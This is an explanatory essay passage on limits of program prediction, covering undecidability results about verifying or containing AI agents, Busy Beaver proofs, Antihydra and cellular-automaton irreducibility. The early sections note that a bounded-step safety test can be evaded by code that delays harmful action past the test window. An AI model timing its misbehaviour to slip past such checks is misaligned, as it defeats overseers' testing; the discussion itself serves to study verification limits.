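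*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining AI, had already remarked that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge expanded on this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers routinely work out some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code. CSER did not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict. A program can be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice, and the response calls unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

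Rice's theorem covers abilities as well as harms. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, an unreviewed preprint, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broad, human-like competence. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of success, and limits on resources, including computing time. If some agents meet the definition and others do not, then no computable procedure can certify exactly those that do, and an agent cannot certify itself either. We can always simulate a run of limited length to its end, so the undecidability presumably comes from the range of agents and tasks. We can still measure one actual system's performance on stated tasks or prove something about it individually.

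A deterministic system does one definite thing on each input, even if there is no method for answering some question about all the inputs. Undecidability is the lack of such a method, not something the system displays. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* therefore overstates the result when it claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior".

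### Building systems that are easier to check

Designers can choose to build programs that they are able to analyse. CSER argued that an AI could be engineered not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a peer-reviewed paper. They assume there is a computable test, called a judge, that accepts or rejects each output given the input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every AI model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They therefore propose building models from parts already proved acceptable, combined in ways that preserve the proof.

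Melo and colleagues also point out that the most common kind of neural network, the feed-forward network, always halts, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers that each perform a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, we can in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result. For L = 300 this is again far too many inputs to run, so they suggest a filter. It applies the judge to each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. For example, a filter could force a network's estimate of the probability that a picture shows a cat to lie between 0 and 1. The filter guarantees that every output passes the judge, but nobody knows how to write a judge for "harmless" in general.

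A single pass through a language model ends for the same reason. But developers now connect such models to tools that run programs and return the results to the model. Franco and Gershenson call this arrangement an agent, and they consider whether it will ever request a program that behaves like a given dangerous program.

One example is an agent called a relay. It receives an input x and requests a tool to run a harmless program p on x. If p returns a result, the relay requests a dangerous program q and then stops. So q runs only if p halts on x, and for a suitable p no procedure can decide this for every x. The undecidability comes from the tool, because the model makes each of the relay's decisions in a fixed, short time.

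The proof assumes that tools may run indefinitely, but real agents usually have time limits. If the tool returns a default answer when p runs out of time, the relay requests q on every input, so the undecidable question becomes trivial and its answer is bad. The relay's instructions also show that it requests q as soon as p finishes, so anyone who read them would reject the relay without solving the halting problem.

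Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable for agents with limits on tool time, on the length of the context (the record the model reads) and on the size of each entry, provided the list of dangerous programs is decidable. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for Life in a bounded region. The agent must eventually stop or repeat a context, but with room for up to 100 entries of a thousand possible values each, their bound on the number of contexts is above 10³⁰⁰. They also show that time limits make dangerous programs recognisable only by changing what counts as dangerous. If the checker compares programs over s steps, it will miss a copy that wastes s steps before doing the same harm. The paper claims that complete verification is out of reach, not that nobody can build a safe agent.

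In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also an unreviewed preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that we may be able to check any one finite machine, but a system that rewrites itself could turn into a different one. The Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, so no general method can certify all the possible successors at once. The property here is whether a system will remain safe after its next change, and the assumptions are that the system can compute anything computable and can modify itself without limit.

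Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can verify one fixed finite system at one moment, but concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. This is too strong as a claim about individual systems. If a program adds a new greeting to its own code every day and can make no other change, its behaviour keeps changing, but we can prove that it will never delete a file. The argument is more worrying for a system that may rewrite itself in any way, because its designers have given up control over which program they will have to analyse.

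### How often the hard cases occur

A theorem that no method works on every program does not rule out a method that fails on only one program in a trillion. To measure how often a simple test fails, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a small abstract computer. The test ran each program for a set number of steps and passed those that had not performed a forbidden action. In all, 1.6 per cent of the programs ever performed that action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent and a 32-step test wrongly passed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. These figures leave out programs whose behaviour he could not establish.

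Unsafe programs in this sample usually misbehaved within six steps, but an author who knows that the test lasts 128 steps can write a program that waits until step 129 to misbehave. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", and does not claim that deployed agents fail or estimate how likely they are to do harm. Random instructions are a poor model of the code that people or AI systems write, so we can infer little about real software from the percentages.

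## How small a program can be and still resist prediction

Pérez-Acle sampled small programs at random. A more thorough approach is to take every program below a certain size and try to work out whether it halts. Researchers have done this for the Turing machine, a very simple computer that Turing described in 1936. Their results show how few instructions a program needs before nobody can say whether it will halt.

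### The longest run that ends

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that rests on one cell at a time. Its program is a table, and the rows of the table are the machine's "states". (The word has a narrower meaning here than it does for Life. A full record of the machine at one moment, with its row, its tape and the position of its head, is its *configuration*.) At each step the machine looks up its current row and the symbol under its head. The entry 1RB, for example, means "write a 1, move one cell to the right and go to row B". A machine that reaches an empty entry stops. Here is a machine with two states:

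| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1RB | 1LB |
| **B** | 1LA | (stop) |

It starts in row A on a blank tape, which has a 0 in every cell. The brackets show where the head is.

```
start     0   0  [0]  0     row A
step 1    0   0   1  [0]    row B
step 2    0   0  [1]  1     row A
step 3    0  [0]  1   1     row B
step 4   [0]  1   1   1     row A
step 5    1  [1]  1   1     row B
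step 6    row B reads a 1, and the machine stops
```

Some two-state machines run forever, but those that halt do so within six steps. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes from a blank tape before it halts, so S(2) = 6. He called the search for such machines the Busy Beaver game.

No procedure can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether a given n-state machine halts by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop, because no n-state machine that halts takes longer. This test starts from a blank tape, but a machine with extra states can write any input on the tape before it begins. The procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Each value of S is still a definite number, and people can try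 to prove the values one at a time.

### How the fifth value was proved

The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Running that machine shows that S(5) is at least this large. Showing that it is no larger requires a proof that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

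An online group, most of whose members had no academic post, completed the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Most of the roughly 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables differ only in entries that the machine never uses. For example, a machine whose first entry is 0RA moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries, so one argument covers 794 billion tables. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when a machine reaches it. It also skips tables that differ only in the names of their rows. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

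The proof passes these machines through a series of *deciders*, programs that try to determine whether a machine halts. Like the analyser that looked for file deletions, a decider may output "unknown" but never gives a wrong answer.

| How the proof deals with them | Machines |
|---|---|
| Running the machine until it halts or repeats itself | 175,373,810 |
| Finding a closed set from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
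| Related methods | 6,617 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps until it halts | 183 |
| Reducing it to a machine already dealt with | 24 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

The simplest decider runs a machine for a limited time and looks for repetition. A machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat forever, like the blinker. More often, a machine repeats the same moves further along the tape, with only blank cells ahead of it, like a glider. The decider also identifies nearly all of the 48 million machines that halt, since only 183 of them run for more than 4,100 steps.

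Other machines run forever without repeating themselves. The following one sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and makes it longer at each end:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1LB | 1RA |
| **B** | 1RC | 1LB |
| **C** | (stop) | 1RA |

The program would stop if it read a 0 in row C, but this never happens. It enters row B only by writing a 1 and moving left, so there is always a 1 just to the right of the head. It enters row C only by moving right from row B, which puts the head on that 1.

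We can restate this argument using a set of configurations that contains every configuration in row A, those in row B with a 1 just to the right of the head, and those in row C with the head on a 1. The set is *closed*, meaning that one step from any member leads to another member. It contains the starting configuration and no halting configuration, so the machine never halts. Most of these configurations never occur when the machine runs, but including them makes the set easy to describe, and we don't need to know how long the block of 1s is at any step.

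The decider that dealt with six million machines builds closed sets automatically. It keeps track of only the row, the cell under the head and a few cells on either side. Suppose it keeps three on each side, and the machine is in row B with the entry 1RC for a 0:

```
before   0 1 1  [0]  1 0 0     row B
after    1 1 1  [1]  0 0 ?     row C
```

A new cell comes into view on the right, and its contents are unknown. The decider looks up every recorded group of three cells on that side that begins with 00 and adds one case for each. If it runs out of new cases without reaching one that halts, it has found a closed set, and the machine never halts. If it reaches a halting case, it outputs "unknown", because the real machine may never reach that case.

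None of the deciders could settle the last thirteen machines. Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known online as Skelet, had singled them out in 2003, and several are named after him. "Skelet #10" keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, which represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). It would halt if the counters got out of step, but a proof shows that they never do.

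"Skelet #1" falls into the glider-like kind of loop, repeating the same 8,468,569,863 steps further and further along the tape, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparent chaos. A computer running a billion steps a second would need about 10³⁵ years to get there, so someone who only watched the machine run would have no reason to suspect a loop. Two contributors, Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki, found the loop with a simulator that skips over long stretches of predictable steps, and Maja Kądziołka then proved it formally.

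The whole argument is written in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq verifies that the deciders are correct, then generates the machines and runs the deciders on them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Readers who trust Coq need to check only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. Readers of Brady's 1983 proof had to take more on trust, because he examined printouts of the last few machines and reported that he was satisfied none of them would stop. The Coq proof confirms his value of 107.

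### Six states and the Antihydra

Every five-state machine that halts does so soon enough for a computer to run it to the end, but this is not true of six-state machines. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor called mxdys, who had also completed the Coq proof, found one that halts after too many steps to write in ordinary notation. A tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The number of steps this machine takes is larger than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

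To predict a machine like this, people need a shorter description of what it does. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* gives the rule that Pascal Michel found in 1993 for the five-state winner. Start with x = 0 and divide by 3. If the remainder is 0, replace x with (5x + 18)/3 and repeat. If it is 1, replace x with (5x + 22)/3 and repeat. If it is 2, stop. This rule summarises all 47 million steps in fifteen values of x: 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2.

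A short description does not always lead to an answer, as the six-state machine called Antihydra shows. In its table below, each state has a column instead of a row:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads 0** | 1RB | 0LC | 1LD | 1LA | 1LF | (stop) |
| **Reads 1** | 1RA | 1LE | 1LC | 0LB | 1RE | 0RA |

In June 2024 mxdys reported that the machine behaved erratically, and another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out its rule. The rule produces a sequence of numbers that starts with 8. If a number n is even, the next is 3n/2, and if n is odd, the next is (3n − 1)/2. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

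We can track this with a running balance that starts at 0, gains 2 for each even number and loses 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if the balance reaches −1.

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even or odd** | even | even | even | odd | even | even | even | odd | even | odd |
| **Balance** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

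On the tape, the balance is the length of one block of 1s. To its right is a second block, whose length is the current number minus four. When the number is odd, the machine removes a 1 from the first block. If that block is already empty, the machine reaches state F reading a 0 and stops.

The numbers seem to be odd or even about equally often, with no visible pattern. Suppose each one were decided by tossing a fair coin. The balance would then rise by 1/2 per number on average. Let P(n) be the chance that it ever falls to −1 from a balance of n. The next toss takes it to n − 1 or n + 2, so

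P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2).

The solution that equals 1 at n = −1 and shrinks towards 0 as n grows is P(n) = rⁿ⁺¹, where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. After the ten numbers in the table, the balance is 11 and the chance of ever halting is about 1 in 322. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, the project has followed the sequence for 2³⁸ numbers, about 275 billion, and the balance has passed 2³⁷. In the coin-tossing model, the chance that Antihydra will ever halt now has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point.

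This is very strong evidence but not a proof, because the rule, not chance, determines every number in the sequence. A proof would have to show that the odd numbers never get far enough ahead. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a bad model can mislead, since some have given a 100 per cent chance of halting for machines that provably never halt. They describe Antihydra's fate with Conway's word "probviously", which means that a claim is obvious on probabilistic grounds but that nobody can prove it.

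Mathematicians lack the tools for such a proof. For some fixed K, each number in the sequence is K × (3/2)ⁿ rounded down, plus 1, and mathematicians know very little about whether numbers of this form are odd or even. Kurt Mahler posed a long-standing open problem about the fractional parts of the same products. Antihydra also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving any positive whole number x when it is even, and replacing it with 3x + 1 when it is odd, eventually leads to 1.

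The Collatz conjecture is about every starting number, whereas Antihydra has only one. Brubaker compares Antihydra more closely with the 5x + 1 variant of Collatz. In that variant, the numbers starting from 7 appear to grow forever, but nobody has proved this. No one knows of an exact link between these problems, so solving one would not automatically solve another, though the methods used for one might help with another.

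Antihydra is one of a growing group of machines that the project calls *cryptids*, whose halting questions look mathematically hard. For some cryptids, even a probability estimate gives no clear answer. One with six states has an estimated 3/5 chance of running forever.

Researchers have decided almost all of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines that remain after the same kind of pruning. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 as still undecided on 30 October 2026 if equivalent machines are counted once, and 1,303 if every machine is counted separately. The wiki also mentions an "informal" count of 998 without explaining it. The figure of 608 is down from 1,214 at the end of February, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a draft of the project's newsletter. The wiki says that AI tools have helped with many of the recent cases.

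Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about Brady, that S(6) will never be proved. Such predictions have often been wrong, but this one has better support than Brady's prediction about five-state machines. Brady could not name a particular machine that no one would be able to solve, whereas proving S(6) requires solving Antihydra.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Nobody has shown that it is impossible to prove whether Antihydra halts. But people have shown that the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove whether some larger machines halt. These axioms, called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), are enough to derive almost all ordinary mathematics.

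Checking whether a proof follows the rules is mechanical, so a Turing machine can list every theorem of ZF. We can design a machine, Z, that does this and halts only if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction, Z runs forever. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. ZF therefore cannot prove that Z runs forever, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

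If Z has n states, ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) either. Suppose it could prove that S(n) is some number k. ZF could also verify, by a very long calculation, that Z is still running after k steps. It would then have proved that Z never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent. The same holds for every number of states above n. In a comment on Aaronson's 2020 blog post *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the logician Harvey Friedman showed that ZF can prove the value of S(m) only if, for each machine with up to m states that runs forever, ZF can prove that the machine never halts.

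The hard part is building Z with few states. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson needed 7,910 states, and Stefan O'Rear later reduced this to 748. Blanchard and colleagues treat 748 as established and list versions with 636 and 432 states that have not yet been verified. The draft newsletter reports a 372-state machine for Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory that deals only with whole numbers.

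Z simply lists theorems, and mathematicians who trust ZF expect it to do so forever. If we add the consistency of ZF as an axiom, we can prove at once that Z never halts, but a similar machine exists for the enlarged theory.

Some famous problems fit into machines smaller than Z. A machine with 25 states can search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, one with 15 can do the same for a conjecture of Paul Erdős in number theory, and one with 744 can do so for the Riemann hypothesis. Even smaller machines may exist for these problems. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF could not prove the value of S(20). After the 2025 result on six states, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether ZF might already fail at seven, eight or nine states. When a reader asked why, he replied that he had "no idea".

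We now know, for every five-state machine, whether it halts when started on a blank tape, but the same question for six-state machines includes unsolved mathematical problems. One of these is whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts. Its rule table, written on one line, takes up 41 characters, compared with 34 for the five-state machine that runs longest before halting. The five-state result does not cover tapes that start with something written on them. Nobody yet knows whether a five-state machine can be universal. If one can, no method can determine for every starting tape whether that machine halts.

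## Whether there is a faster way than running the program

Running a program for n steps will always, in principle, show what it does at step n, as the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science*. Sometimes much less work is enough. The blinker in Conway's Game of Life, for example, alternates between two states, so it is back in its starting state at generation 1,000,000 and every other even-numbered generation. Wolfram argues that most programs with complicated behaviour have no such shortcut.

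Much of Wolfram's evidence comes from *elementary cellular automata*, which are simpler than Life. The cells form one endless row, and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. For example, the rule with outcomes 01011010 is rule 90.

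| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule 30** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rule 90** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rule 110** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rule 128** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rule 146** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

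Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Here are the first rows of each, starting from one black cell:

```
          Rule 90                Rule 30
row 0     . . . . # . . . .      . . . . # . . . .
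row 1     . . . # . # . . .      . . . # # # . . .
row 2     . . # . . . # . .      . . # # . . # . .
row 3     . # . # . # . # .      . # # . # # # # .
row 4     # . . . . . . . #      # # . . # . . . #
```

To find the shortcut for Rule 90, replace the black cell with the number 1 and let each new cell be the sum of its two neighbours. The result is Pascal's triangle:

```
row 0             1
row 1           1   1
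row 2         1   2   1
row 3       1   3   3   1
row 4     1   4   6   4   1
```

A sum of two numbers is odd exactly when one of them is odd and the other is even, so the odd numbers in the triangle are the black cells of Rule 90. Row t of the triangle lists the coefficients of (1 + x)ᵗ. Squaring 1 + x gives 1 + 2x + x², which becomes 1 + x² if we drop the term with the even coefficient. Squaring again and dropping the even term gives 1 + x⁴, and each further squaring doubles the exponent. Twenty squarings give row 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, in which only the first and last coefficients are odd. That row of Rule 90 therefore has a black cell at each end and 2,097,151 white cells between them. Simulating Rule 90 up to that row would take about 1.1 trillion cell updates.

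Other rows are almost as easy to compute. The number 1,000,000 is a sum of seven different powers of two, so its row is a product of seven factors such as 1 + x⁶⁴. Multiplying them out gives 2⁷ = 128 terms, one for each black cell in the row. The shortcut also works for other starting rows, because each black cell produces its own copy of the pattern and overlapping black cells cancel in pairs. At step 1,048,576, a cell is black if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right was black.

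Nobody has reported a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. We can predict its left edge, because every row from row 2 onward begins with two black cells and a white one, and the fourth cell is white in even rows and black in odd rows. The fourth cell of row 1,000,000 is therefore white. But the column under the starting cell begins 1101110011, with no visible pattern, whereas the same column in Rule 90 is white from row 1 onward. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) stated that nobody knew how to get an arbitrary cell of Rule 30 without running the system.

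In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column, which Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest* lists:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Does each colour occur equally often on average?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps of work?

*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the center column of Rule 30 does not become periodic in the first billion steps, though this doesn't prove that it never will. Ordinary simulation takes on the order of n² cell updates to reach the nth cell of the column. The third prize question asks whether computing that cell requires at least on the order of n operations. Even if it does, a method much faster than simulation could still exist.

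News outlets do not seem to have reported a solution by early December 2026. The questions have gone unanswered for seven years, but that is weak evidence that they are too hard to answer. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported in November that people using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September.

### Defining computational irreducibility

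A formula can give a planet's position after a million orbits without following each one. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, Wolfram contrasts this with Rule 30. His principle of *computational irreducibility*, as Zenil and colleagues state it, is that some computations have shortcuts but most non-trivial ones take roughly as many steps to predict as to run. A faster computer can carry out those steps in less time but cannot skip many of them. Wolfram inferred the principle from numerical experiments and suggested that it explains why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

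The principle is hard to state precisely because any single run has a trivial shortcut, which is a program that stores the answer and prints it. For example, "Print 116" gives the final population of the R-pentomino without simulating any generations, although somebody had to run the pattern before writing that program. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore ask about a single program that takes any step number n and gives the state at step n. Such a program can't just store the answers, because the list would have to be infinite.

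"Faster" also depends on the machine. A one-tape Turing machine needs time proportional to the square of a word's length to check whether the word is a palindrome, but a two-tape machine needs only time proportional to the length. Treating blocks of cells as single symbols can also speed up most machines by a constant factor. A definition of "faster" therefore has to specify the kind of machine and ignore constant factors.

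Wolfram's idea is that the only way to reach step n is through all the earlier steps. If we take this literally, no automaton would meet the condition. For example, we could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back in the last row. This would give the right result without following Rule 30's own sequence of rows, but it would save no work.

Zwirn and Delahaye considered and rejected some simpler definitions of irreducibility. One would call an automaton irreducible if its nth state is always harder to describe than the number n, but this would include an automaton that only adds a black cell to each end of a black row at every step. Another would require each state to take a long time to compute from its shortest description, but this would exclude any program that answers yes or no, since a single "yes" is quick to print even if working out the right answer for every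 n takes a long time.

Their own definition compares the paths that different programs take. Let f(n) be the state at step n. An *enumerator* for f is a program that computes f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n), and T(n) is the time that the fastest enumerator takes. Another program *approximates* an enumerator if, on its way to f(n), it produces results r₁, r₂ and so on in order, and one fixed program can convert each rᵢ into f(i) in F(i) steps, where

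F(n) = o(T(n)/n).

T(n)/n is the average time the enumerator spends on each state. The letter o means that F(n) becomes negligible compared with this average as n grows. The function f is computationally irreducible if *every* program that computes f(n) for all n approximates an enumerator.

Therefore, no program that computes f can be more than a constant factor faster than the fastest enumerator. Any program that computes f can be modified to pause at each rᵢ and convert it into f(i). The modified program is an enumerator, so it must take at least about T(n). The conversions take a negligible part of that time, so the original program must also take at least about T(n).

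The 2011 definition seems too strict for whole rows of an automaton. The fastest enumerator for n rows of Rule 30 takes about n² operations, an average of n per row, so a conversion must take much less than n. That is too little time to reverse the colours of a row with 2n + 1 cells, so computing the rows in reversed colours would still count as a different path. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) solves this problem by allowing a conversion to take time proportional to the average.

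Neither version has a proven natural example. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that a rigorous proof for Rule 110 was still missing. The 2011 candidates included Rules 30 and 110, the nth prime number and the powers of 2 in base ten, but the powers of 2 look like a poor choice. Zwirn observed in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) that a program can reach a power of 3 by squaring, which skips some of the earlier powers. The same method gives 2⁶⁴ in six squarings, through 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 2³². A sequence can therefore look as though it has to be computed step by step until somebody notices a shortcut.

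### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut. According to the *time hierarchy theorem*, programs with more time can solve more problems. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in on the order of n² log² n steps for every input of length n, but that no program can solve in on the order of n² steps for every input.

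The proof adds a time limit to the argument behind the halting theorem. Here D runs any program P on P's own text for a limited number of steps and gives the opposite answer if P finishes in time. No program that always finishes within the limit can match D on every input, because the two differ on that program's own text. D takes only somewhat longer than the limit, because it has to carry out P's steps and count them.

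Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal Turing machine. If such a machine could run every program much faster, every program would have a large shortcut, which contradicts the theorem. They bound the possible speedup at a factor of about log² n. So there is no general method for getting the results of programs much faster than running them. But this result concerns all programs and inputs together, so a particular program may still have an excellent shortcut, and we can't tell from the theorem whether Rule 30 has one.

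*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110 as follows: a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Cook had earlier proved that this rule is universal. The starting row encodes a Turing machine and its tape using a central pattern, a second pattern that repeats forever to its left, and a third that repeats forever to its right.

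Cook's proof uses *tag systems*, which work on a string of symbols. In one common kind, each step looks up the leftmost symbol in a table, adds the corresponding symbols to the right-hand end, and deletes the two leftmost symbols. Tag systems can imitate Turing machines, and moving patterns in Rule 110 can imitate a related kind of tag system. The original chain of imitations was exponentially slow, so a modest computation might need an enormous number of steps of Rule 110. A fast way of predicting Rule 110 would therefore have been little use for predicting other programs.

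Neary and Woods (2011) describe in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* how they removed this obstacle. They found a way for the tag systems to imitate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown. Rule 110 inherits the improvement, so predicting t steps of it from a given starting row is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A P-complete problem belongs to P, and a parallel computer can quickly convert any other problem in P into it. A very fast parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore give one for every problem in P.

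With one processor for each cell, a parallel computer can update a whole row of Rule 110 at once. It reaches step 1,000,000 in a million rounds instead of about a trillion single updates. A very fast parallel method would need only some fixed power of log t rounds to reach step t. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so this would be about 400 rounds if the power were 2, or 8,000 if it were 3. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer can solve this quickly with a polynomial number of processors. If P and NC are different, Rule 110 has no such method. Neary and Woods noted that most researchers believe they are different, but no one had proved it when they wrote.

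Rule 90 has a very fast parallel method. A cell's colour at step t depends only on whether an odd number of certain starting cells are black. Pascal's triangle gives the positions of these starting cells, and a parallel computer can combine their values in pairs in about log t rounds.

P-completeness is weaker than irreducibility in Wolfram's sense. Even if P and NC differ, some method might reach step t of Rule 110 in √t rounds, or a thousand rounds for a million steps. The result covers arbitrary starting rows, including those that encode computers, so it does not imply that Rule 110 is hard to predict from a single black cell.

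### Predicting the outline without the detail

The main reply to Wolfram is that people seldom need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that a physicist usually wants only large-scale information, which may be easy to predict even when the details are not. Their 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives the full method for *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by grouped or averaged states.

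The researchers divide the row into blocks of N cells and give each possible block a coarse colour. They then run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks and record what the middle block becomes. The coarse-graining works if the coarse colour of the result depends only on the coarse colours of the three blocks. There is then a coarse rule that gives the same answer as running the original rule and grouping the cells afterwards. If the coarse-graining fails, they try other colours or change N.

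Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random in detail. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a cell becomes black only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black if all three of its cells are black and white otherwise. Three adjacent black cells depend on five cells in the previous row, which must form three overlapping triples from that list. No triple on the list begins with 01, so the first triple can't be 001. It can't be 100 either, because the second would then have to be 001 and the third would have to begin with 01. The first triple must therefore be 111, and so must the other two, which means the five cells are 11111.

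Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in the previous step, which come only from seven, which come only from nine. If we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black when all its cells are black, then after three steps a block is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start. Every three steps of Rule 146 therefore change the blocks as one step of Rule 128 would, since Rule 128 makes a cell black only if all three cells above it were black. Rule 128 is easy to predict because every black stretch loses one cell at each end in every step. If the longest black stretch in the starting row of Rule 146 has 1,000 cells, then after 500 steps no three neighbouring cells will be black, whatever the rest of the row contains.

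This prediction discards a lot of information. Seven of the eight possible blocks count as white, and Rule 128 does not track what happens inside them. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one white block into another in a starting row of Rule 146, and the difference spread without limit through the detailed pattern but never appeared in the coarse one. They call such information *relevant* because it affects what the original rule does later. Other information is *irrelevant* because the original rule soon erases it, so leaving it out loses nothing in the long run.

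Coarse-graining worked for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other sixteen are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the search failed on these rules because it needed more computing power, but they were not sure that the method could work on them. A successful check covers all the possible sets of three blocks, which proves that the coarse rule is right for every starting row and at every later time. This answers Zenil and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can be sure such predictions hold so generally.

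The method is less useful for prediction than the figure of 240 suggests. For Rule 110, one successful coarse-graining sorts the 64 possible blocks of six cells into 63 colours, so it hardly simplifies anything. Another works because Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010. If we call that block black and all others white, the coarse row is entirely white after the first coarse step. This is correct, but we can't use it to predict the output of a computer built in Rule 110, because that output is in the detail we have discarded.

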